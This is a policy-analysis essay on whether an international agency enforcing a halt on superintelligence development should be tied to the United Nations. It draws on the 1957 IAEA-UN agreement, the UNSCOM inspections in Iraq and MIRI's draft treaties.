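While the twelve were in Washington, the Secretary-General's Advisory Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy was in New York, considering what the agreement with the UN should contain. Its seven members were Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, India, the Soviet Union and the United States, and Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld chaired it. The Assembly had asked him to study the question with the committee's help.

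The American delegation gave the committee a list of ten principles, which the United Nations (1956) circulated on 26 March. Under the first, the UN would have recognized the IAEA as "the specialized agency" responsible for carrying out the objectives in its Statute, while the IAEA functioned as an autonomous organization. The Americans argued that this was fully consistent with Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter, the basis for specialized agency status, but admitted that the case had "certain unusual features". The tenth principle would have limited the Assembly's financial recommendations to the administrative budget, and Article XVI of the final agreement contains a version of that limit.

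The American list also included a promise to help the Security Council, in almost the same words as the later Article IX. Specialized agencies such as the WHO had already promised the Council similar help in their own agreements with the UN. The American government evidently thought that a specialized agency could have duties to the Security Council.

Hammarskjöld's principles dropped the label "specialized agency". The United Nations' *Study of the Question of the Relationship* is dated 2 April 1956, and the Assembly received the principles on 20 April. In the key principle, quoted by Bechhoefer and Stein, the UN recognizes the IAEA as "the agency, under the aegis of the United Nations", responsible for taking action under its Statute to accomplish its objectives. This is almost the same as the American sentence, but it replaces "specialized" with Eisenhower's phrase. As Wadsworth reported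 that month, the relationship would be similar to a specialized agency's, but without the name.

The change of wording let governments interpret the agreement differently. In 1957 the Soviet delegate to the committee argued that the agency stood "in a much closer relationship" to the UN than the specialized agencies did, and that the word "aegis" was there to show it. The Canadian delegate took the word to imply the UN's "over-all authority". India's delegate stressed the qualification that followed, "as specified in this agreement". The Americans still had the autonomous agency they had wanted from the start.

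Papadimitropoulos attributes the agency's unusual status mainly to its work on safeguards, and this explanation fits the history fairly well. The Soviet Union objected in 1954 that a specialized agency would not answer to the Council, and Article 57 of the Charter does not list security among the fields such agencies cover. However, the American paper suggests that the law did not require a different status. The security role gave governments a reason to want one, and the Soviet Union pressed the point hardest.

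### Who negotiated with whom

States opened the Statute for signature on 26 October 1956. They also set up a Preparatory Commission, which had to negotiate a draft agreement with the UN before the agency existed. On 12 November, in the United Nations' *Authorization for the Advisory Committee Established by General Assembly Resolution 810 (IX)* (1956), Hammarskjöld asked the Assembly to let his Advisory Committee negotiate for the UN. The Assembly agreed on 11 January 1957.

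Although the negotiation was now formally between two organizations, many of the same people were on both sides. The *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) lists the commission's eighteen member states, which include all seven members of the Advisory Committee. Carlos Bernardes of Brazil was president of the commission and also represented his country on the committee. The UN Secretariat officials were the only participants who represented the UN alone, and they defended it and its existing agencies with some vigor.

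The specialized agencies had reason to worry, because nuclear technology touched nearly all of their work. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, the International Labour Organization (ILO) was preparing codes to protect workers from radiation, the WHO wanted a say in where to put reactors and how to dispose of their waste, and UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, was planning a conference on training nuclear specialists. Under its Statute, the IAEA could also set safety standards, including standards for labour conditions. In September 1956 the ILO told the conference on the Statute that an agency dealing solely with atomic energy could not be responsible for protecting workers' health.

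### The closed meeting of 29 May 1957

The Advisory Committee went through the draft agreement article by article in a closed meeting on 29 May 1957. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting* (1957) shows how most of the clauses took shape. The committee had two texts, one from the UN Secretariat and a revision by the Preparatory Commission.

#### "Primarily"

The commission wanted the UN to recognize the IAEA as the agency "primarily responsible" for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Martin Hill, a UN official who dealt with economic and social affairs, replied that the UN's agreements with specialized agencies deliberately avoided defining their responsibilities, because those responsibilities overlapped. Ralph Bunche, one of Hammarskjöld's under-secretaries, added that the word "primarily" would only irritate the other agencies, which already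 opposed it vigorously. He argued that it implied their atomic work would be secondary to the IAEA's, an implication the Statute did not support. Teaching about atomic energy in schools, for example, would be UNESCO's concern.

Most governments disagreed with Hammarskjöld about the word "primarily." Britain thought it stated a basic principle, that the IAEA had primary but not exclusive responsibility. Brazil wanted to keep the word and settle the boundaries later, in separate agreements with each agency. The French delegate conceded that the Statute did not justify the word but found it useful because it showed that the Assembly wanted atomic work to be centralized. Canada argued that it could even be read as a limit, because it left room for other bodies. The United States would have kept it and added a phrase protecting the specialized agencies. Only India sided with the Secretariat, arguing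 that the word was unnecessary. Hammarskjöld acknowledged that the majority was against him and reserved his position.

#### The Assembly's agenda

The commission's draft would also have obliged the Secretary-General to put any item the agency proposed on the General Assembly's provisional agenda. Hammarskjöld refused, arguing that under the Charter he could not bind himself to do this and could only bring a question to the attention of the Assembly or another UN organ. There had to be a chance to discuss an item before anyone finally adopted it.

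Bernardes then objected that the draft obliged the agency to include the UN's items on its agenda. He suggested that if the UN would only consider the agency's proposals, the agency should only have to consider the UN's. Bunche doubted whether the two organizations needed to be equal. Hammarskjöld reminded the committee that the agency was to work "under the aegis" of the UN and noted that specialized agencies accepted the same obligation. India, Canada and the United States supported him, and the committee approved the article.

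The duties in Article VIII are therefore unequal for two reasons. The Charter limited what the Secretary-General could promise, and most of the committee viewed the UN as the senior partner on the question of agendas, though not on the word "primarily".

#### The International Court

Leaving out the label "specialized agency" caused a legal problem. Article 96 of the Charter lets the Assembly authorize other UN organs and specialized agencies to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions, and the IAEA was not clearly either. A month earlier, Bechhoefer and Stein had called it a question of "somewhat academic interest" whether the IAEA counted as a specialized agency for this purpose. But Constantin Stavropoulos, the UN's Legal Counsel, warned that giving the agency access by some other route might amount to rewriting the Charter, and that nobody could predict how the Court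 would react.

Arthur Lall of India agreed, and recalled that the Assembly had decided after a long discussion to avoid the term "specialized agency" for the IAEA. The Soviet delegate, V. S. Emelyanov, thought the conclusion absurd, because an agency that stood closer to the UN than the specialized agencies should not have fewer rights. Britain preferred the Secretariat's text as legally sound but would accept the commission's if the majority wanted it.

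Wadsworth suggested that the agency put its own questions to the Court, with the Assembly authorizing each one. Bernardes answered that if the Assembly could authorize one request, it could authorize all future ones. Hammarskjöld considered the commission's draft a departure from the Charter, and the participants ended the discussion by asking the Secretariat for a new text. The final Article X, which led to a general authorization, is closer to what Bernardes wanted. It does not name the Charter provision the UN would use.

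#### The security clauses

The committee spent little time on the articles that matter most for enforcement. The rule that the agency may not withhold confidential information from the Security Council comes from a few words that Bernardes proposed adding to Article II "for the purpose of clarifying the text". The committee accepted them without recorded argument. It approved Article IX after changing one phrase. France's only request about reports of non-compliance was that the agreement not specify which organ of the agency should send them.

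The negotiating record is silent on these clauses, probably because the Statute had already settled the duty to report violations. The record therefore offers little help with the questions the clauses have left open, such as how far "assistance" to the Council extends. The drafters of a halt treaty would be unwise to assume that somebody thought these points through in 1957.

### How an exchange of letters settled the dispute

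The Advisory Committee and the Preparatory Commission met jointly on 24 June 1957 and approved the whole draft except the word "primarily". The United Nations' *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957), which went to the Assembly a month later, omits the word. In return for its removal, Bernardes and Hammarskjöld agreed in their exchange of letters to record that the agency, which existed specifically for this field, would have the "leading position" in it.

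Bunche had feared that the specialized agencies would find the word in a treaty that was bound to influence their own agreements with the IAEA, and this arrangement kept it out. It also gave the governments that wanted a lead agency a written understanding, which both organizations took note of when they approved the agreement. The Board of Governors recommended approval on 11 October 1957. The General Conference approved the agreement on 23 October, in the IAEA's *Relationship Agreement Between the Agency and the United Nations* (1957), and the General Assembly approved it on 14 November.

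The Secretariat's victory did not last long. UNESCO, the agency Bunche had used as his example, recognized the IAEA's "primary" responsibility in a later agreement that the United Nations published, and cited the exchange of letters as part of the basis for it.

### Why the rivals could agree

By 1956, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the IAEA to exist, but for different reasons. Gerard Smith, an American official who attended the conference on the Statute, saw "little or no mutuality of interest" between them and wrote in *Observations on the IAEA Conference* (1956) that they were "cooperating" to advance opposing political interests. For instance, both had opposed any change to the composition of the Board. The United States feared that reopening the formula would delay or wreck the conference, while the Soviet Union wanted to protect the places the formula gave to Poland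 and Czechoslovakia.

Joining the agency also committed a state to little. Wadsworth pointed out that a member promised only to pay a small share of the agency's administrative costs. It did not have to supply nuclear material or accept any inspection. Smith expected most countries to keep getting their nuclear technology directly from one of the major powers, in which case the general acceptance of safeguards "may prove somewhat illusory".

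The superpowers could accept leaving the agency's status vague and its reports to a Security Council that either could block, because the agency's inspectors would be visiting other countries' reactors. A halt agency would have to inspect the United States and China too, which would give both governments far more reason to fight over each of these clauses.

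## The case for tying a halt agency to the United Nations

The milder version of the case for a UN tie would copy the IAEA's 1957 agreement. A halt agency would have its own treaty, board, budget and inspectors, and would report to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The stronger version would place the agency directly under UN authority. Its nearest precedent is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq.

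### States that stay outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If a government refused to join a halt treaty and let a company try to build superintelligence on its territory, it would be breaking no promise, and the halt agency would have no right to send inspectors. The treaty's members could pressure the government but could not legally oblige it to stop.

The Security Council could order a state to halt an AI training run even if the state had violated no agreement, because the Council's powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter depend on a threat to the peace. The Council would first have to determine that the run was such a threat. It could then order the government to stop the run and admit the agency's inspectors, and order every other state to stop selling that government chips. Under Article 103 of the Charter, UN members' duty to carry out such decisions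 prevails over their duties under other treaties, so a supplier could not use a trade agreement to justify continued sales.

The Council has already used these powers to create something close to a chip-tracking system. The United Nations' account of UNSCOM describes the mechanism, which the Council approved unanimously in March 1996 to monitor Iraq's imports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The exporting country had to notify a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA of each contract, and later of the shipment date, the point of entry and the end user. Iraq had to declare each planned import and confirm its arrival. Inspectors then visited the site, tagged the item and added it to their inventory. They assumed that any undeclared import of these goods was for a banned weapon, so it could be destroyed. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII, the duty to notify bound all exporting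 states, even those that had never agreed to report their sales.

That mechanism covered one defeated country. In 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to ban training runs on its territory that exceed the threshold, without waiting for nearly 200 governments to ratify a treaty.

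Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a resolution binding all states to a halt. But a halt would achieve little unless the United States and China accepted it, and once they had given up superintelligence, they would have good reason to want everyone else bound too. If they could persuade France, Russia and the United Kingdom to go along, the Council would probably be the quickest way to bind other states.

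None of this strictly requires a relationship agreement. The Council can act under Chapter VII on information from any source, and any UN member may bring a dangerous situation to its attention. An agreement would let the Council hear from a technical body as well as from a rival's intelligence service. The agreement could also oblige the agency to help the Council in countries outside the treaty. For Iraq, the Council asked the IAEA's Director General to take on the nuclear inspections, the kind of assistance that Article IX of the 1957 agreement covers. Without a similar clause, a halt agency's members could argue over whether it was entitled to spend their money inspecting a state that had never joined.

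### Inspectors who do not punish

The IAEA's inspectors leave judgement to the Board of Governors and any serious punishment to the Security Council. This makes their work easier, since they have to return to the same facilities for years. Engineers at a data centre are more likely to answer an awkward question if the person asking cannot impose sanctions on their country.

Separating findings from enforcement also reduces the harm a mistaken finding could do. Inspectors might be unable to tell whether a cluster was training a banned model or doing something harmless. If a finding by the agency led automatically to sanctions or an air strike, an error could start a war. Knowing this, the governments on the agency's board might refuse to make a finding at all. They could speak more freely if another body decided whether to use force.

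The agency would still need to be backed by the possibility of punishment. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts the Secretary-General convened in 2023, credits the IAEA with "perhaps the most visible censure" of states that fail to comply. The report attributes this to inspections and monitoring combined with the threat of Security Council action.

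The disadvantage is delay, because two bodies have to reach a decision instead of one, and a training run leaves them little time.

### Members, money and staff

Almost any country with enough electricity could host a large cluster if it could get the chips, so a halt agency would want almost every country as a member. The IAEA has come close to this. According to the advisory body, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements with it. The agency's help with civilian nuclear technology gave them a reason to sign. A halt agency could offer a similar bargain, such as access to AI systems that are below the threshold and useful for medicine or science.

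The UN also gives smaller countries a voice. An agreement between the United States and China would leave them out, yet they would have to live with the result and help enforce it. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (July 2026), a representative of El Salvador described many member states as "eager to finally have a say" in how the world governs AI. Governments that have had a say in the rules are less likely to shelter companies that evade them.

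Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the most advanced AI chips, is not a UN member, and China would resist any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state. The IAEA had the same problem and still inspects Taiwan's reactors under an agreement that also involves the United States. A halt agency would need a similar agreement, and a close tie to the UN would probably make it harder to negotiate.

Under an agreement modeled on the IAEA's 1957 agreement, the agency would keep control of its own budget, staff and inspections. A government worried about UN bureaucracy or about being outvoted in the General Assembly would therefore have less to fear from such an agency than from a body inside the UN.

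Using the UN's existing courts, pensions and travel documents can save a new agency a lot of time. The Security Council demanded Iraq's disarmament on 3 April 1991. The United Nations' chronology of the commission's work, *UNSCOM*, shows that an agreement on the inspectors' rights came into force on 14 May and that the first chemical weapons inspection began on 9 June, 67 days after the Council's decision. The agreement took many of the inspectors' privileges and immunities directly from existing UN conventions. By contrast, the IAEA's Statute came into force three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech.

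The comparison makes the UN look somewhat better than it should, because Iraq had just lost a war and was in no position to bargain. Still, a halt agency would have to start inspecting soon after states agreed to stop, or the first violators would have a long head start. The advisory body saw a similar benefit in basing a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, where funding and administrative procedures already exist.

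### An inspectorate under the Security Council

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council made a formal cease-fire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with the chemical, biological and missile programmes and assisted the IAEA with the nuclear one. In resolution 715 of October 1991, the Council described the commission as its own "subsidiary organ".

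UNSCOM had an unusually direct line of authority. It had no founding treaty for governments to ratify and no board of governors to vote on its findings. Its Executive Chairman, at first the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, reported to the Security Council through the Secretary-General. Twenty other commissioners, including one from each permanent member, met about twice a year to discuss policy and results.

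UNSCOM's powers went far beyond those in an ordinary safeguards agreement. Under the May 1991 agreement with Iraq, inspectors had the right to "unimpeded access to any site or facility" that they needed to inspect. They could move around the country without notice, interview people, copy records, take samples abroad for analysis, photograph sites from the air and install monitoring equipment. UNSCOM could also take possession of chemical and biological weapons and destroy them, along with the factories that made them. It chose additional sites for the IAEA's inspectors to visit.

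A halt agency with similar powers could enter any data centre unannounced, copy its logs and code, question its engineers and remove its chips. It could also tell the Council what it had seen without first persuading a board to find the state in non-compliance. These are serious advantages for anyone who thinks a single successful training run could be catastrophic.

UNSCOM also got results, although Iraq obstructed it from the start. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme, a claim it abandoned in 1995. It did not accept the Council's plan for long-term monitoring until late 1993, two years after the plan had become binding. UNSCOM carried out more than 250 inspection missions by the end of 1998. SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* concludes that inspectors had by then identified and destroyed all the prohibited items and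 facilities, and had a working monitoring system.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, credited this result to inspections, sanctions and trade controls working together, and judged the combination more effective than people realized at the time. That supports tying a halt agency to the UN, because the Security Council could combine all of these measures and make them binding.

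#### What happened when the Council split

The Carnegie Endowment also wrote that the greatest weakness of the inspections was "in New York, not in Iraq". Iraq played the Security Council's permanent members off against each other until there was too little political support to continue the inspections. The Washington Institute recounts that UNSCOM withdrew in 1998, the bombing of Iraq followed in December, and Iraq refused to let the commission back in.

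UNSCOM's mandate came entirely from the Council, so it could not outlast the Council's support. When its second chairman, Richard Butler, finished his term in June 1999, nobody appointed a successor. The Council spent months negotiating over a replacement body, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq still had disarmament obligations, while France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* describes Resolution 1284 as a compromise.

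The Security Council adopted the resolution creating a new monitoring commission for Iraq on 17 December 1999 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999), a press release on the meeting, shows how weak the agreement was. The Russian delegate warned that his country's decision not to block the resolution did not mean it had agreed to see it enforced. China's delegate accused UNSCOM, the previous commission, of misleading the Council and acting without its authorization, and wanted the Council to exercise "absolute control" over the new one.

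China got part of what it wanted. The Council reserved the right to approve UNMOVIC's chairman, organizational plan and work programme. It also required the IAEA to seek its approval for the agency's work programme in Iraq, so even an autonomous agency loses some independence when it accepts a Council mandate. The resolution also tied sanctions to the inspectors' reports much more directly than the IAEA's ordinary procedure does. If UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported 120 days of full co-operation, the Council intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time, and an adverse report from the head of either body would end the suspension.

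Employing all of UNMOVIC's staff as UN civil servants, which the Arms Control Association lists among the reforms after UNSCOM, was plainly an improvement. Governments had lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors, along with aircraft and equipment, and the lent goods and services were worth about twice the $25–30 million a year that it spent in cash. Relying so heavily on a few governments exposes an inspectorate to suspicions about whose interests it serves.

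UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until late 2002, and SIPRI notes that they had only four months there before the 2003 war. The Council therefore had no weapons inspectors in the country for nearly four years. The IAEA kept limited access because Iraq's safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the right to check the country's declared nuclear material, which its inspectors did in January 2000. This is a good reason to prefer the milder tie, since an agency with its own treaty does not lose all its access when Council members disagree.

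#### Whether a Council organ could enforce a halt

UNSCOM's history has led some experts to want a permanent version. Before UNMOVIC closed, Barbara Hatch Rosenberg and Terence Taylor argued that it should be considered for verification work beyond Iraq, and a 2004 article in Disarmament Diplomacy took up the idea. The article warned that while UNMOVIC waited for a decision on its future, its staff might leave and its funding from Iraqi oil sales might run out. That decision required a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto. But if the Council creates an inspectorate without an expiry date, the veto can also protect it, because any permanent member that wants inspections to continue can block a resolution to end them.

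The bigger difficulty is that UNSCOM inspected a defeated country with no seat on the Council. The United States and China would have to consent to a Council organ with UNSCOM's powers over their own data centres, and could block any later attempt to strengthen it. Neither seems likely to agree, because a treaty agency would give it more say over how inspections work.

Combining a treaty with Council powers looks more promising. A treaty agency could inspect its members, including the United States and China, and the Council could give it extra powers over a particular state that refused to join or threw its inspectors out. That is roughly what happened in Iraq, where the IAEA already had a safeguards agreement and the Council gave it much stronger rights. The agency would have UNSCOM's powers where it most needed them, and the rest of its work would be based on the treaty, so a split in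 the Council could not end it.

### How specific the existing proposals are

Many people who have called for an "IAEA for AI" want an international inspectorate but do not specify how it would relate to the UN. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which the company's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". For any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, this body could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The post does not mention the UN or specify whom the body would report to.

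OpenAI proposed an inspectorate that would let development continue under supervision rather than halt it. In the same post, it argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult and would require something like a global surveillance regime.

Global News reported in June 2023 that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that "only member states can create it", not the UN Secretariat. That is correct for an agency with its own treaty, so he could do little more than encourage member states to act.

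Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was slightly more specific in February 2025. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* reports that he wanted an institute like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, and a separate body of many countries above it. The proposal leaves open what the institute would have to report and what the upper body would have to do.

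#### The 2024 advisory body

The High-level Advisory Body was explicitly tasked with considering the functions, form and timing of a new international agency, but decided not to recommend one. The case for an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers had "not been made thus far", and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organization. The body instead proposed a small AI office in the Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General.

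However, Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the body, said this did not mean the UN would never need such an agency, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. The report names developments that might justify one, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI and signs of emerging "superintelligence". It also warns that if states wait for the threat to appear, their response could come too late.

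The advisory body's sketch of a possible agency resembles a halt agency in several ways. The agency might monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, verify that states kept their obligations, and investigate and report serious breaches. The advisory body specified a reporting line for a small office without inspectors, but it did not specify who would receive this agency's reports, even though the agency might badly need a reporting line.

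The advisory body also doubted how well the nuclear analogy fits AI. It said nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and expected AI-based weapons to be neither. This objection is fair against an agency that would police every harmful use of AI, but weaker against a halt agency, which would mainly watch for very large training runs. Those require expensive clusters that use a great deal of electricity.

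#### The 2025 panel on artificial general intelligence

A more urgent proposal came from a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, convened the panel. Jerome Glenn, who heads the think tank The Millennium Project, chaired it, and its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue.

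*Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) lists the panel's four recommendations: an observatory to track progress and warn governments, a certification system for safe AGI, a UN framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. The convention would sort AI into tiers of risk, with licensing, joint research facilities for the riskier work, and "red lines or tripwires" on development. A red line could amount to a halt, but the panel did not specify any. It said of the agency only that "something like the IAEA has been suggested" and that AGI would be far harder to govern than nuclear energy.

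The High-Level AGI Expert Panel wanted a UN agency but did not specify whether it should be a subsidiary organ, a specialized agency or an autonomous body like the IAEA, or when it would go to the Security Council. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) reports that the panel submitted its work to the President of the General Assembly and asked for a dedicated session on AGI. When Glenn briefed the former presidents again a year later, a feasibility study for the agency was still only a proposal (Glenn, *Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026).

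The campaigns for a halt have added little on this point. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition but does not name an institution to enforce it. MIRI's draft treaty includes an appeal to the Security Council among the possible responses to a violation, which is more than the advisory body or the AGI panel specified. None of these proposals contains an equivalent of the 1957 agreement, which sets out separate duties to report, answer requests and protect confidential information.

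### What the UN's AI panel and dialogue can do

The UN already has two bodies that deal specifically with AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities*, a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Its job is to assess existing research and publish one main report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not recommend a ban. It may set up working groups and update the Assembly twice a year. The resolution gives it no right to enter a data centre or to demand information from a company or government.

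The dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and other interested groups, held for up to two days a year and alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs write a summary. In 2027 they will also consult governments about "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. These would inform the UN's review of its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy, but the resolution would not make them binding.

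Both bodies cover only non-military AI. A halt agency could not accept that limit, because any government that wanted to continue a training run could call it military. The Assembly may also reconsider the two bodies' terms at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

The United States, whose consent a halt would need most, resisted even this modest arrangement. Its representative, according to the Inquirer, said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel has no such authority, so an inspectorate would presumably face much stronger opposition from the same administration.

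The panel could still be useful to a halt. According to its United Nations website, it first met in person in April 2026. It published a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports a warning from Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. If the Security Council had to decide whether a training run threatened the peace, an assessment by scientists from every region would carry more weight than one from a rival government.

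The panel could also help decide when a halt should end. The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes that depend partly on scientific consensus, and somebody would have to judge whether the consensus existed. The panel could report on the state of scientific opinion without exceeding its mandate. However, it is not well prepared for the task because it has no working group on AGI, according to Glenn's briefing, which cites Bengio.

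## The case for a halt agency outside the United Nations

The Security Council cannot force the United States or China to stop an AI training run, because either could veto the order. A halt agency that depended on the Council would therefore be weakest against the two countries it most needed to restrain. Alternatively, the governments that control advanced AI could make their own agreement, inspect one another, and enforce the terms themselves.

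MIRI has published two versions of such an agreement. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft from November 2025. The two drafts limit chips and training in nearly the same way but put different governments in charge.

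### Who governs in each draft

The book treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with organs much like the IAEA's: a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The council would have the same five permanent members as the Security Council and ten states elected to two-year terms, but no member would have a veto. A simple majority would decide most questions, including whether to inspect a suspected site at short notice. Eight states could therefore send inspectors into an American data centre even if all five permanent members objected.

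The council could also change the training threshold by a majority of the members present and voting, after trying for 24 hours to reach consensus. Since ten members make a quorum, as few as six states could raise or lower the threshold for the whole world.

The November agreement starts with a two-member council of the United States and China, which decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of a halt agency, and either country can veto its decisions. Other states can join, and the council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote.

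| | Book treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states, including the five permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| Assembly of all parties | Meets at least once a year, one vote each | None, apart from a review conference every three years |
| Ordinary council decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Short-notice inspections | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
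| Regular budget | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members pay |
| Information on declared training runs | The agency keeps it unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with the United States and China |
| Amendments | Every party must accept | The council decides alone |

Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has no board, so they presumably mean the IAEA's, where no state has a veto. The book treaty's council is much closer to the IAEA's board than theirs is.

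### Why start with two countries?

In their notes on Article III, which sets up the council, Scher and colleagues argue mainly that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that neither would rely on an international body to watch the other. Each would therefore run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services and everything the technical body collects, which that body may not filter or withhold. They intend the design to give each country the assurance it needs while "sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy".

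The United States and China would also have a strong reason to recruit every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both countries would have enough influence to bring in nearly all other states.

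MIRI argued in a follow-up post in November 2025 that a coalition could stop most countries outside it by denying them chips. American, Taiwanese and Dutch firms dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. If China, the United States and their close allies joined, a country outside the coalition would find it almost impossible to make state-of-the-art hardware, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Governments can refuse to sell without a Security Council resolution, which answers much of the case for using the Council to bind states outside the treaty.

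Export controls would not work against the founders, however. China and the United States have large stocks of chips and many of the people who know how to use them, so their arrangement with each other has to hold without outside pressure.

#### The two vetoes

The November agreement cuts the number of countries with a veto from five to two, but it lets those two use it earlier. Under the IAEA's procedure, a permanent member of the Security Council cannot on its own block an inspection or a finding of non-compliance. It can use its veto only once the case reaches the Council. Under the November agreement, China could block a short-notice inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding of its own non-compliance.

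The vetoes are an advantage for decisions about training. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and neither country can relax the limits without the other's consent. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. Their view is reasonable, since under the book treaty a bare majority could raise the threshold over the objections of both leading AI powers.

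But the limits also need tightening periodically. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the ban on research failed to slow that trend and one country blocked a lower threshold for two years, a developer could get about nine times as much out of a training run of the same size. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it.

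A smaller council would also probably not always decide faster. Two governments that agree can act within hours, and fifteen would likely take longer. But if the two disagree, they have no way to break the tie, while a council of fifteen can take a vote.

The best reply is that neither the United States nor China would need a finding from the council to know that the other was cheating. Each would have the technical body's raw data, its own spies, and inspectors at the other's declared training runs. If one country vetoed a finding against it, the other could still react to the violation.

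### Enforcement without waiting for the Security Council

Both drafts have almost the same Article XII, on "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the limits, any party may take necessary and proportionate steps to prevent it. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Outside emergencies, the parties should first try other approaches, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. In an emergency, a party may act without trying any of these, including the appeal to the Council.

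A state also needs no prior vote to act. It decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, and the Executive Council reviews the action under Article XII. If the Council finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it may respond as it would to any other violation. Under the November agreement, however, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council takes serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Scher and colleagues note that recommendations from the council in their November agreement "may be similarly escalated", which gives the UN one further role. This provision appears only in the commentary and creates no duty to report. The IAEA's Statute is stricter because it requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds.

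Scher and colleagues spell out the possibility of force because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believed that their survival was at stake and made clear that they would defend themselves, it argues, even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test them. Germany and Japan have no permanent seat on the Security Council, and France, which has one, is not on the list.

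#### A wartime alliance as the model

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the nuclear non-proliferation system is a poor model for a halt. That system is meant to keep weapons that already exist away from most states, while a halt would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating something new. MIRI instead compares its agreement to alliances between rivals against a common enemy, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union in the Second World War.

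The seven alliances MIRI lists, from the Greek cities that fought Persia to the coalition against the Islamic State, show that bitter rivals can co-operate when they are frightened enough. But by MIRI's dates, the longest lasted ten years and three ended within two, and MIRI thinks a halt might have to last for decades. The IAEA has lasted for almost seventy years, through the Cold War and after it, and its members did not have to fear the same thing the whole time.

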